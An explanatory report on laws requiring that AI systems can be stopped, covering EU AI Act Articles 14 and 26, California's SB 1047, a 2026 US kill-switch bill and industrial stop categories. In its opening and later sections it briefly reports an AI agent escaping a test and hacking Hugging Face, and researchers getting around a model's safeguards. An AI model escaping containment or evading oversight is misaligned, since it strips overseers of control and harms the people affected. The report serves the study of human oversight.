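# Legal mandates for stop buttons and full-shutdown capability in AI systems

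## What it means to require that an AI system can be stopped

A stop mandate is a legal duty to ensure that someone can halt an AI system or the model inside it. Politicians and journalists usually call this capability a "kill switch". The EU included a stop mandate in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. That same year, the California legislature passed a bill with one, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to require a kill switch for the most powerful systems, days after an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quoted a supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the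 strongest models can shut one down when it malfunctions or slips out of human control.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explained that companies can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many computers at once, so no single switch turns it off. A mandate therefore has to specify which part of the system somebody must be able to halt, and the parts often belong to different companies.

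### The parts of an AI system

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a very long list of numbers that its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying the finished weights is no harder than copying any other large file. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model to produce outputs, a process called inference.

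Suppose a furniture maker wants software to buy its timber, screws and packaging. It writes a program that sends requests over the internet to a model trained by another firm, the developer. The program sends the model a description of the stock, a list of suppliers' prices and an instruction to keep a three-week supply of screws. The model returns text that names an action, such as requesting a quotation from one supplier. The program carries out that action through the furniture maker's email and payment accounts, adds the supplier's reply to the description, and sends everything back to the model. Each round takes at least one run of inference, and a single purchase may take dozens of rounds.

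An AI agent combines a model with a program that lets it act through tools, accounts or other software, often over many steps. Agents are a large part of why legislators have returned to the subject. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu pointed to the autonomous "agentic" systems that AI companies now deploy when it announced the House bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, an agent's error can take effect without a person acting on it, such as when the agent sends a bad purchase order straight to a supplier.

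In this example the model is hosted, meaning that its weights stay on servers the developer runs or rents. The furniture maker could instead have chosen an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and run it on its own machines. It could then have fine-tuned the model by training it a little further on its past purchases. Lawyers and legislators call the result a derivative, a word that covers any copy of a model, whether unmodified, fine-tuned or combined with other software. The choice between hosted and downloaded weights matters a great deal to someone who wants to stop the agent, because the developer can refuse the furniture maker's next request if it hosts the model but never receives that request if the furniture maker runs a downloaded copy.

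### Three things "stop" can mean

One Friday evening, a supplier's website starts returning an error after each order. The purchasing agent treats the error as a refusal and orders the same lorryload of oak again every few minutes.

The narrowest remedy is a stop control, meaning a button, command or procedure by which a person halts one AI system in use. When someone in a company's purchasing department uses it, the department's program stops sending requests to the model and stops placing orders, while the model goes on serving the developer's other customers. Such products already exist. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. Blocking them matters because a program that has lost its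 link to the model may still hold a queue of approved payments and the passwords to make them.

Halting a purchasing agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed. Deliveries may be on their way, some of them paid for, and the agent may have been the only thing keeping track of which. For this reason, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A safe state is a condition in which a halted system causes no further harm, including harm from the halt itself. For a purchasing agent, it might mean that no payments are open and a person can see a list of outstanding orders. For software that controls a machine, cutting out halfway through a movement could be more dangerous than continuing.

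Switching off the model is a much broader stop. When the developer ends inference or closes access to it, every system built on that model loses it at once, including the furniture maker's agent, a hospital's transcription service and a bank's help desk. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, Roll Call reported, so it suspended access for all users. It redeployed the models when the department lifted the controls later that month.

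Switching off a model used by thousands of businesses would be far out of proportion to one furniture maker's agent ordering too much oak. It makes sense when the fault lies in the model itself and could appear in any system built on it. Even then, it may fail to stop a particular agent. If the furniture maker's program switches to a second developer's model whenever the first is unavailable, the orders resume within seconds. SB 1047 went beyond switching off a model in use, because its term "full shutdown" covered training a model as well as operating that model and all derivatives under the developer's control.

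The remaining option is to act on the computers, by cutting their power, their network connection or their permission to run. This appeals to governments because it does not depend on the help of whoever operates the model. In the United Kingdom, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a cyber security bill proposed a "last-resort" power for ministers to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of the AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. Lord Clement-Jones put forward a similar measure in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The control could also be built into the hardware. Axios notes that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation, which an authority could withhold.

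This kind of stop is blunt in a different way, because it also shuts down unrelated systems in the same data centre. The one that serves the furniture maker's model may also run a payroll system and a hospital's records. Somebody also has to know which computers to cut off. The developer of a hosted model can supply a list, but nobody may have one for a model that has been downloaded.

### Having a stop, using it, and ordering its use

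A law can require a company to be able to stop an AI system, specify when someone must stop it, and give a public authority the power to order a stop. The term "kill switch" does not distinguish among these three provisions, although a legislature can enact any of them without the others.

SB 1047 dealt mainly with the ability to shut a model down. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, as the bill was titled, would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. Such a duty doesn't require a company to use that ability. If the furniture maker's agent has a working stop button but the night shift lets the oak deliveries continue until Monday, the company has still complied. Lawmakers can also require less than ability. A California State Assembly analysis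 describes a mid-2025 version of SB 53, the bill that followed SB 1047, that would have required developers to disclose information about their capacity to shut a model down, but not to maintain that capacity.

Rules on when to stop a system more often come from the companies themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI rewrote its procedure so that an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. According to Axios, the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so the agent stops if they are undecided. Article 14 contains no comparable trigger. It requires that the person overseeing a system be able to interrupt it, but leaves the decision to that person.

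The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require companies to keep a shutdown capability and allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order its use after certain incidents. A shutdown order has no effect if the company can't carry it out, and without outside authority the decision is left to the company, which loses revenue for every hour that the model is off.

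The Anthropic suspension shows how poorly the three can match in practice. No stop mandate required Anthropic to be able to withdraw its models; it could do so because it hosted them. The government used an export power that Congress had not designed for shutdowns. The order restricted only one group of users, but the company could comply only by excluding everyone. A bare duty to be able to "shut down" a model would not have solved this problem, because the company needed to be able to stop the model for some users and not others.

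### The main measures and their status

None of the four measures that dominate this debate yet obliges a company to be able to stop an AI system.

| Measure | Date | Content, in brief | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted 2024 | Stop control for the person overseeing a high-risk system | Law, but the duty does not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
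| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Developer must be able to carry out a full shutdown | Never became law |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (US) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Shutdown capability, and a federal power to order its use | Before the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Executive Order N-9-26 (California) | Signed 18 September 2026 | Request for advice on a kill switch for the most advanced models | In effect, with no duty on developers; recommendations published 18 November 2026 |

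The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, recently postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026) but left the stop button in Article 14. High-risk systems are those in uses and product types, such as recruitment or medical devices, that are subject to the Act's strictest design duties. An agent that buys screws would probably not be high-risk, so the furniture maker may never have to provide a stop button under this article.

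Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants a vote on his AI Kill Switch Act before the present Congress ends in January. He said in November that it "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. The bill was still in committee at the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it does not pass in time, it will lapse and Lieu would have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats take the majority in January and have elected him chair of their caucus.

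California has moved faster, though so far it has produced only an executive order and proposals. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law, including a kill switch whose efficacy an independent verification organisation, a kind of outside auditor, would check on an ongoing basis. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the governor was reviving an idea he had vetoed two years before. The advice went further than the order had asked. As the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it proposes that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

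These are still recommendations. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". A Californian stop mandate therefore looks more likely than it did after the 2024 veto, but much of its effect would depend on wording that has not been written yet.

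The furniture maker's weekend raises three questions that the wording of any such mandate has to settle. The first is whether stopping the agent is enough when fourteen lorries are still on the road. The second is how a company shows that its stop works before anyone needs it. The third is whether the duty covers copies, including one that the furniture maker might have downloaded, retrained and left running in the basement.

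## A stop control for the person overseeing the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the narrowest kind of stop, the stop control. The Act requires the provider, the company that places the system on the market, to make a stop possible. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, has to assign someone to use the stop control. For example, if a software company sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

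The European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 opens by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The second paragraph emphasizes risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other design requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This makes the overseer's job harder, because the remaining faults are those that testing and careful design failed to remove.

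### What the provider must supply

Under paragraph 3, a provider can ensure oversight by building measures into the system, identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the ranking program, a built-in measure might be a button on the recruiter's screen that pauses the ranking. A measure for the deployer might be instructions for the supermarket's IT staff on how to disconnect the program from the database of applications.

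The words "when technically feasible" apply only to the built-in measures. A provider that cannot build them must still work out, before the sale, what the deployer should do instead. Read literally, the paragraph also lets a provider rely on the deployer's measures alone when a button is feasible, since it accepts "either one or both". The main limit on that choice is a requirement that oversight be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A telephone call to the IT department might be enough for a program that ranks applicants overnight, but it would be hard to defend for one that acts every few seconds.

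Under paragraph 4, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. Under point (d), they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The stop control comes last, in point (e).

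All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the stop control is a matter of judgement rather than a fixed feature. The provider makes that judgement first, and Article 14 gives no examples of systems for which a stop would be disproportionate. The provider of a program that marks school essays might argue that a button to halt the marking would add little, because teachers can already protect pupils by disregarding a mark. The same phrase can also raise the standard, since a stop procedure that takes ten minutes is hardly appropriate for a system that can do serious damage in one minute.

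The "or" in point (e) is ambiguous. The overseer must be able "to intervene in the operation" of the system "or interrupt the system" through a stop button or similar procedure. A provider could take this to mean that either ability is enough, so a recruiter who can adjust the ranking criteria halfway through would not need a stop control. It could also mean that the overseer must have both options and may choose between them. The second reading fits the paragraph better, because point (d) already allows people to override individual outputs, and point (e) would add little if a further power to make adjustments were enough.

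AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, came close to the stricter reading in a non-binding guide. It interpreted point (e) as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. Later in the guide, it said that there must be a mechanism for deactivating the system immediately, whatever the system's level of autonomy. A provider that supplied only a written procedure would satisfy the first passage but perhaps not the second. The guide predates the amendments of July 2026 and AESIA has said it will update it, so a provider would be unwise to rely on either passage.

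Article 14 allows a "similar procedure" in place of a physical stop button and sets no time limit for the halt. It generally leaves the decision to intervene to the overseer, but it has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate.

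### What the deployer's staff must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Authority is easy to overlook. If a recruiter notices that the ranking program is rejecting everyone with a foreign diploma, but needs a director's permission to halt it, the program will keep rejecting people until the director gives permission.

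The article does not limit how many systems one person may oversee or set how much of the working day the job should take. Deployers may organise their own staff as long as they carry out the measures the provider has indicated. The supermarket chain could therefore assign the ranking program to a recruiter who has many other duties. People would probably dispute whether that recruiter had the "necessary support" after something had gone wrong.

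Article 26 also contains the instruction to stop that Article 14 lacks. A deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that using it according to the instructions may present a risk, as the Act defines it. It must also inform, "without undue delay", the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. The threshold is low, since the deployer needs only a reason to think that a risk may exist. But the duty to suspend use falls on the organisation rather than on the person at the screen, and it has no stated deadline.

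The duty to suspend also depends on use "in accordance with the instructions". If the danger arises because the supermarket's staff ignored the manual, the literal wording does not require a suspension, although the supermarket would have breached its separate duty to follow the manual.

The firmest stop in Article 26 applies to police who use AI to search recorded material for a particular suspect. They generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review, though they may apply up to 48 hours late. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the personal data connected with it. Someone outside the organisation makes the decision, and the people running the system have no discretion to ignore it.

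### Which systems need a stop control, and from when

The European Commission explains in presenting its draft guidelines on high-risk systems that a system can fall into this category in two ways. The first is through product law, which covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is through the system's intended use. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas concerned as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It adds that human involvement does not take a system out of the category, so Article 14 would still apply to the supermarket chain if a recruiter approved every shortlist.

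Small differences in function can determine whether a provider must supply a stop control. In the draft examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a program that scores or ranks applicants is high-risk even though recruiters can override it. A program that only organises CV information for recruiters to search is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, and so is one that schedules interviews. Exempt programs can still harm applicants, for example by losing a page of a CV, but Article 14 does not require their providers to supply a stop control.

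The treatment of AI used in water, gas, heating, electricity and road traffic depends on whether it is a safety component, according to RTR, the Austrian regulator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, redefined that term. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the recitals, which explain the law's aims, a system intended solely for convenience, efficiency or performance does not have a safety function.

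The second half of the definition could bring some of those systems back in, because software that a utility bought to save electricity can still endanger people when it fails. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page suggest that the Commission will apply this half sparingly. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network counts as high-risk, but a program that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid does not. The Commission acknowledges that bad forecasts could affect the grid's stability, but excludes the program because it has no direct link to the potential harm. A grid operator might well want to be able to stop such a program quickly, but Article 14 would not oblige the provider to make that possible.

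Under the Omnibus, AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine no longer falls directly under Article 14, even though machinery is the field with the most experience of stop buttons. The Commission must instead add requirements to the European Union's machinery law that reflect the AI Act's design duties, including human oversight. These must apply by 2 August 2028, but the wording that robot manufacturers will have to follow does not exist yet. For certain other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already offers equivalent protection.

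The postponed start dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and water supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many systems will be exempt for longer than that. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit before that date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the software house first sells its ranking program in November 2027, a supermarket could buy an identical copy in 2031 with no stop control. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but there is no such deadline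 for private employers.

### What a safe halt looks like

Article 14 requires a halt in a safe state but does not define "safe state". Designers of industrial machines have faced the same problem for much longer. For example, a robot arm that loses power while holding an engine block may drop it.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot manufacturer's manual, describes how each applies to a robot. The last column below shows what each might mean for the furniture maker's purchasing agent, although the standard doesn't cover purchasing software.

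| Stop category | What happens to the machine | A rough equivalent for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately and comes to rest however it can | The program ends at once, perhaps halfway through an order |
| 1 | It stops in a controlled way, then loses power | The program completes or cancels the current order, hands over a list of open ones and shuts down |
| 2 | It stops in a controlled way and keeps its power | The program places no new orders but stays connected and goes on recording deliveries |

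A category 0 stop is closest to what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch". It is right for a circular saw that has caught somebody's sleeve. For the purchasing agent it would probably be the worst of the three, because nobody would know whether the last payment had gone through. A category 2 stop keeps track of the fourteen lorries, but it leaves a faulty program running with access to the company's accounts, and how much that matters depends on the fault.

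No single stop category is right for every machine. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that the choice depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. Article 14's phrase "appropriate and proportionate" allows the same kind of reasoning. A provider who applied it would consider what harm each way of stopping could cause before designing the button.

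Machine safety also offers a precedent for leaving the button out. ISO 13850, the international emergency-stop standard, exempts machines if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk (ISO, 2015). This exemption is narrower than Article 14's qualifier because it depends on whether a stop would reduce the risk, whereas "proportionate" might also let a provider argue about cost.

Engineers also treat the stop button as a backup. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a guide from the supplier Motor Control Warehouse, calls emergency stops a "complementary protective measure". The machine's guards and design are supposed to provide most of the protection. Article 14 gives human oversight a similar role when it stresses the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements.

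Some of the machinery rules go further than Article 14. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a vehicle-like machine must, where safety requires it, have an emergency device that can slow and stop it if the main device fails. The emergency device must have a fully independent control. A stop button built into the AI program would not meet that standard, because the button may not work if the program freezes. A safe stop can also depend on keeping part of the machine working. For example, the regulation requires that the driver still be able to steer during the time the machine needs to stop if the power steering fails.

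Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The last condition means the machine can keep running only while it receives regular confirmation that somebody is in charge. Article 14 would allow an AI provider to build a system this way, but it requires only a stop control that a person has to operate.

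### Halting a recruitment system and a water supply

Suppose 500 people apply for jobs at the supermarket chain's new warehouse. The program has ranked 300 of them, and the chain's software has automatically sent rejections to the lowest-ranked 200. A recruiter then notices that the program has marked down everyone with a gap in their employment, including people who had been caring for children, and presses stop.

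The halt is physically harmless. The other 200 applications sit in a queue, and the chain can have people read them, which at one minute each would take more than three hours. That is tedious but manageable. Waiting causes problems if the warehouse opens on Monday or an applicant accepts another job in the meantime, but the chain can reduce them by adding staff or moving the closing date.

The rejections are harder to deal with. Stopping the program does nothing for the 200 people who have already received one, and reading only the remaining applications by hand would mean judging the two groups by different standards. A safe state for this system would therefore have to include stopping the program, sending no further rejections, and letting the recruiter see which applicants the program had scored and what had happened to them. Point (d) of Article 14, the power to reverse an output, probably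 matters more here than the stop button. The logs also help, because Article 26 requires deployers to keep those under their control for at least six months, long enough for the chain to go back through the rejections if it finds the fault only in the spring.

A water supply presents almost the opposite problem. A town's water utility might use an AI controller to adjust pumps and valves so that pressure stays within safe limits. Given the Commission's view of an AI pressure sensor, the controller would very likely be high-risk. One night it might begin to raise the pressure in an old district where the pipes cannot take it.

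If the operator's stop button cuts power to the pumps, the shutdown may do more damage than the fault. A large pump that stops suddenly can send a pressure wave through the network and burst a main. Low pressure can let dirty water seep in through leaks, and it leaves the fire brigade with dry hydrants. Freezing every pump and valve at its last setting would avoid the pressure wave, but settings that were adequate at 3 a.m. will be wrong by 7 a.m. because demand rises in the morning.

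The operator needs to remove the AI from control while the water keeps flowing. This might mean returning the pumps to an older automatic controller with fixed limits, or giving the operator manual control. The AI program can then stop at once. AESIA similarly paired immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan, which is a plan for restoring the work the system had been doing. The water utility's plan has to take effect in seconds, and it needs equipment and trained people as well as a document.

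The division between provider and deployer also causes trouble here. The provider can build the button and describe the handover, but the utility owns the pumps. If the utility has dismantled the old controller to save money, or the last engineer who could run the network by hand has retired, the button no longer leads to a safe state, even if the provider has not changed the software. Paragraph 3 allows the provider to leave measures of this kind to the deployer. That arrangement makes sense only if the utility keeps the fallback working for as long as it uses the AI, which may be many years after the sale.

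### Whether overseers use the control

In both examples somebody noticed the fault, but critics of human oversight doubt that this will happen often enough. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, quoted Johannes Walter of the ZEW economic research centre as saying that too many people see oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about AI once a human is looking over it. Walter considered over-reliance a chief problem, because people accept a recommendation in place of their own judgement. This is a researcher's assessment, not a measured rate of failure, but a better stop button cannot fix the weakness he describes, since a recruiter who trusts the system's ranking has no reason to halt it.

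In the recruitment example, the unfair treatment of career gaps was visible only across many applications. The recruiter looking at any one of them would have seen a low score and a plausible reason for it. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes whom Andrews also interviewed, pointed out that second-guessing a system is hard when nobody can understand how it reaches its decisions. Kutterer hoped the Act would push developers to work on this problem.

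The European Commission seems to expect that some human oversight will exist only on paper. One of its examples of a high-risk system is a background-check program whose output heavily influences who advances, although human review is "formally part of the process". In another, a ride-hailing platform's algorithm sets drivers' pay and "appeals rarely alter outcomes". The Commission wrote these examples to illustrate how it would classify systems, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. They do show that a regulator cannot learn much about who is making the decision just by checking that there is a reviewer.

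Defenders of Article 14 can reply that its critics overlook the law's other requirements. The paragraph that requires a stop button also requires that overseers be able to understand the system, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires that they have training and authority. A provider whose system had a stop button but an incomprehensible display would therefore fail to comply.

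The reply is right about the text, but it assumes that understanding and awareness lead people to act. Walter also doubted that they do. Judges, for instance, are highly trained in their own work, but Walter said there was little research on what would improve their judgement of AI advice. A person who understands automation bias can still approve a mistaken recommendation at the end of a long shift. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of a tendency to trust the machine too much, but it sets no standard for how often they should catch its mistakes.

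AESIA suggested a test called a forced error mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to see whether staff notice. In one example, a system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. AESIA's guide limits the function to test environments, since a wrong dose in real use could reach a patient.

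Such a test would give a deployer a record of how many planted errors each person caught, which is better than a training certificate. The record probably overstates how well they perform in normal use, because people who know they are in an exercise look harder than they would after a thousand correct recommendations in a row. The test also checks whether a doctor corrects one bad dose, which is a different decision from halting the whole system. To test the decision to halt, a deployer would have to plant a series of errors and see when, if ever, someone stopped the system.

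The guide also recommends that in most high-risk uses a person should validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. This reduces the need for an emergency stop, since the system can do little without approval. However, it also creates the conditions in which people are most likely to over-rely on the system. A recruiter who has to review 500 rankings in a day has less than a minute for each, and approving a ranking is quicker than disagreeing with it.

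Training people to press the button more readily is also not enough. Walter noted that people sometimes distrust a system when its decision is sound. In the warehouse, an unnecessary halt means a few hours of reading. At the water utility, it means a sudden handover in the middle of the night, which carries some risk, and an operator who has made that mistake once may hesitate the next time. The less disruptive and risky a stop is, the less the outcome depends on the operator being certain, so the utility has good reason to spend money on the fallback controller as well as on training.

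## A duty on the developer to be able to shut down its model

A recruiter at a supermarket and an operator at a water utility can each stop only the AI system they use. If both systems run on the same faulty model, every organisation that uses the model has to notice the problem and shut down its own system. California's SB 1047 would instead have required the company that trained the model to be able to shut it down.

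The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed that August, required a developer, before training a model, to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The early deadline makes sense because a developer can't be sure what a model will do until the model has been trained. Some failures also happen during testing, as with the agent that hacked Hugging Face.

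### Which models the duty covered

Until 2027, a newly trained model would have counted as a covered model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). That computing power also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices at the start of training. The developer would have estimated this cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

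Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Together they reach 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds (about 116 days), or roughly 28 million hours of chip time. If a chip costs $4 an hour to rent, training costs about $111 million, and a developer that goes slightly over the limit on operations needs a shutdown capability. At $3 an hour, training costs about $83 million and the developer doesn't need one, even though the model is the same.

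From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations by regulation, but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, presented this as a reassurance that only the legislature could lower the threshold. This threshold would have protected small companies. But because computing power keeps getting cheaper, it would also have allowed developers to train increasingly capable models without meeting the cost condition.

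A company could also become a developer, with its own duty to be able to shut down the resulting model, by fine-tuning someone else's covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. That much computation would take about five weeks on the same 10,000 chips, so the furniture maker that retrains a model on its old purchase orders would be far below the threshold.

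The bill appears to contain a drafting mistake about cheaper fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned with less computing power than the threshold counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a version that the developer had spent $50,000 fine-tuning for a bank as neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so a full shutdown might not have included it. The June version of the bill had no such cost condition. A court might have included the bank's version by treating it as still the original covered model, since more than 10^26 operations had gone into it, but the bill did not make clear whether it was.

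The duty also had two exceptions for government. The bill defined a developer as a person or a nongovernmental organisation, so a government laboratory that trained its own model would have been exempt. The requirements also would not have applied where they would "strictly conflict" with a federal contract. For instance, if a Department of Defense contract prohibited any interruption of service, the developer could probably have excluded the military's copy from its shutdown plans, but it would still have needed to be able to stop the model for everyone else.

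### What a full shutdown would have stopped

A full shutdown had three parts: training, the model in use and its derivatives, the last two only where the developer controlled them.

Training is usually the easiest of these to stop. Developers save the weights at intervals, so they can normally resume from the last saved copy, and no customer depends on an unfinished model. Stopping a model in use is much more disruptive. A developer that ran the same model behind a public chatbot, a programming assistant and a service for hospitals would have needed to be able to stop all three, as well as any copies its staff used for research.

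The definition was unclear about developers with several models. It refers to "a covered model" but then to "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", which could include derivatives of models with no fault. The narrower reading, in which a developer must be able to shut down each model together with its own derivatives, is more sensible, because shutting down a company's other models would add little safety if only one were faulty. It also fits another part of the clause, which mentions the effects of shutting down "the covered model, or particular covered model derivatives".

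A full shutdown would have left the model's weights on the developer's servers, and the bill set no conditions for restarting the model. A developer could therefore have shut a model down and restarted it the next day, provided it complied with the bill's other requirements.

The table compares this duty with the stop control in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

| | Article 14: stop control | SB 1047: full shutdown |
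|---|---|---|
| What brings something under the rule | The use of the system, or the product it is part of | The computing power and money that went into training |
| What stops | One AI system in use | Training, the model and the derivatives the developer controls |
| Who can stop it | The person overseeing the system | The developer |
| When the ability must exist | Before the system goes on the market | Before training begins |
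| How the rule deals with harm from the halt | The system must stop in a safe state | The developer must consider disruption to critical infrastructure |

An effective law might well include both duties, because they deal with different faults. A recruiter may notice that a ranking program is rejecting carers, which the model's developer would probably never see. But the developer may notice that a model has begun helping users in several countries break into computer systems, while each of its business customers sees only its own ordinary traffic.

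### What the bill left to the developer

The bill did not define "promptly", although it gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and 30 days to publish a changed safety protocol. The omission may have been deliberate, because stopping a training run in one data centre takes much less work than shutting down a service that runs in dozens. But a developer that needed two days to find and stop every copy could have argued that this was prompt for a system of that size, even though an agent can do a great deal of damage in that time.

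The developer also decided when it would use the shutdown. It had to write a safety and security protocol that described "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown", but the bill didn't list any conditions. One developer might have promised to shut down its model after any escape from a test environment, and another only after an escape that had already caused serious harm.

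This discretion was limited because the developer had to carry out the protocol as written. If it had promised to shut down after an escape, waiting would have broken the law as well as its own policy. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. A promise to shut down "if risks become unacceptable" would probably have failed that test.

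A developer could still have chosen weak conditions. If the Attorney General sued, a court could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol and compared the protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The comparison would have put pressure on a company with much weaker conditions than its competitors, but there would have been much less pressure if the whole industry had chosen weak ones. A developer could also have loosened its conditions later, as long as it published the revised protocol, with any permitted redactions.

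Another clause came closer to specifying when developers had to stop. It prohibited them from offering a covered model to the public or using it commercially if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill limited that term to events such as mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so a break-in that cost its victim $5 million would have fallen far below the threshold.

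The prohibition also did not apply when a developer was only training or reasonably evaluating a model. If an agent escaped during a test, the prohibition would have kept the developer from releasing the model while the risk remained unreasonable, but would not have required it to end the test. Any duty to shut the model down would have come mainly from the conditions in the developer's own protocol, and from a general duty to take reasonable care. Those conditions would therefore have been the most important part of the bill for incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

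The developer was also left to judge the harm that a shutdown might cause. When shutting down a model, it had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a water utility's pump controller depended on the model, for example, the developer might have phoned the utility and waited for the operator to switch to an older controller before shutting the model down.

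This provision was sensible but incomplete. It applied when the developer was enacting a shutdown, which might have been too late to find out which customers ran water systems. The developer may not even know about customers who reach its model through another company's software. The bill also didn't say how long a developer could wait, or how it should weigh a certain disruption to one town's water against an uncertain danger to many more people. Its definition of critical infrastructure was based only on effects within California, so the developer had no duty to consider a utility in Arizona.

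SB 1047 gave no official a general power to order a shutdown. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation and asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The committee's summary of the June version had listed a court-ordered full shutdown as a possible remedy, along with deletion of the model and its weights, but only after harm or under an imminent threat to public safety. The final text no longer named those remedies and allowed injunctions in general terms, without limiting them to cases of harm or imminent threat.

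A judge could therefore probably have stopped a training run simply because the developer had not built a shutdown capability, even if nobody had been hurt. This would have helped enforce the duty, but it was less suited to emergencies, because the Attorney General would first have had to identify a violation and persuade a court while the model might still be running.

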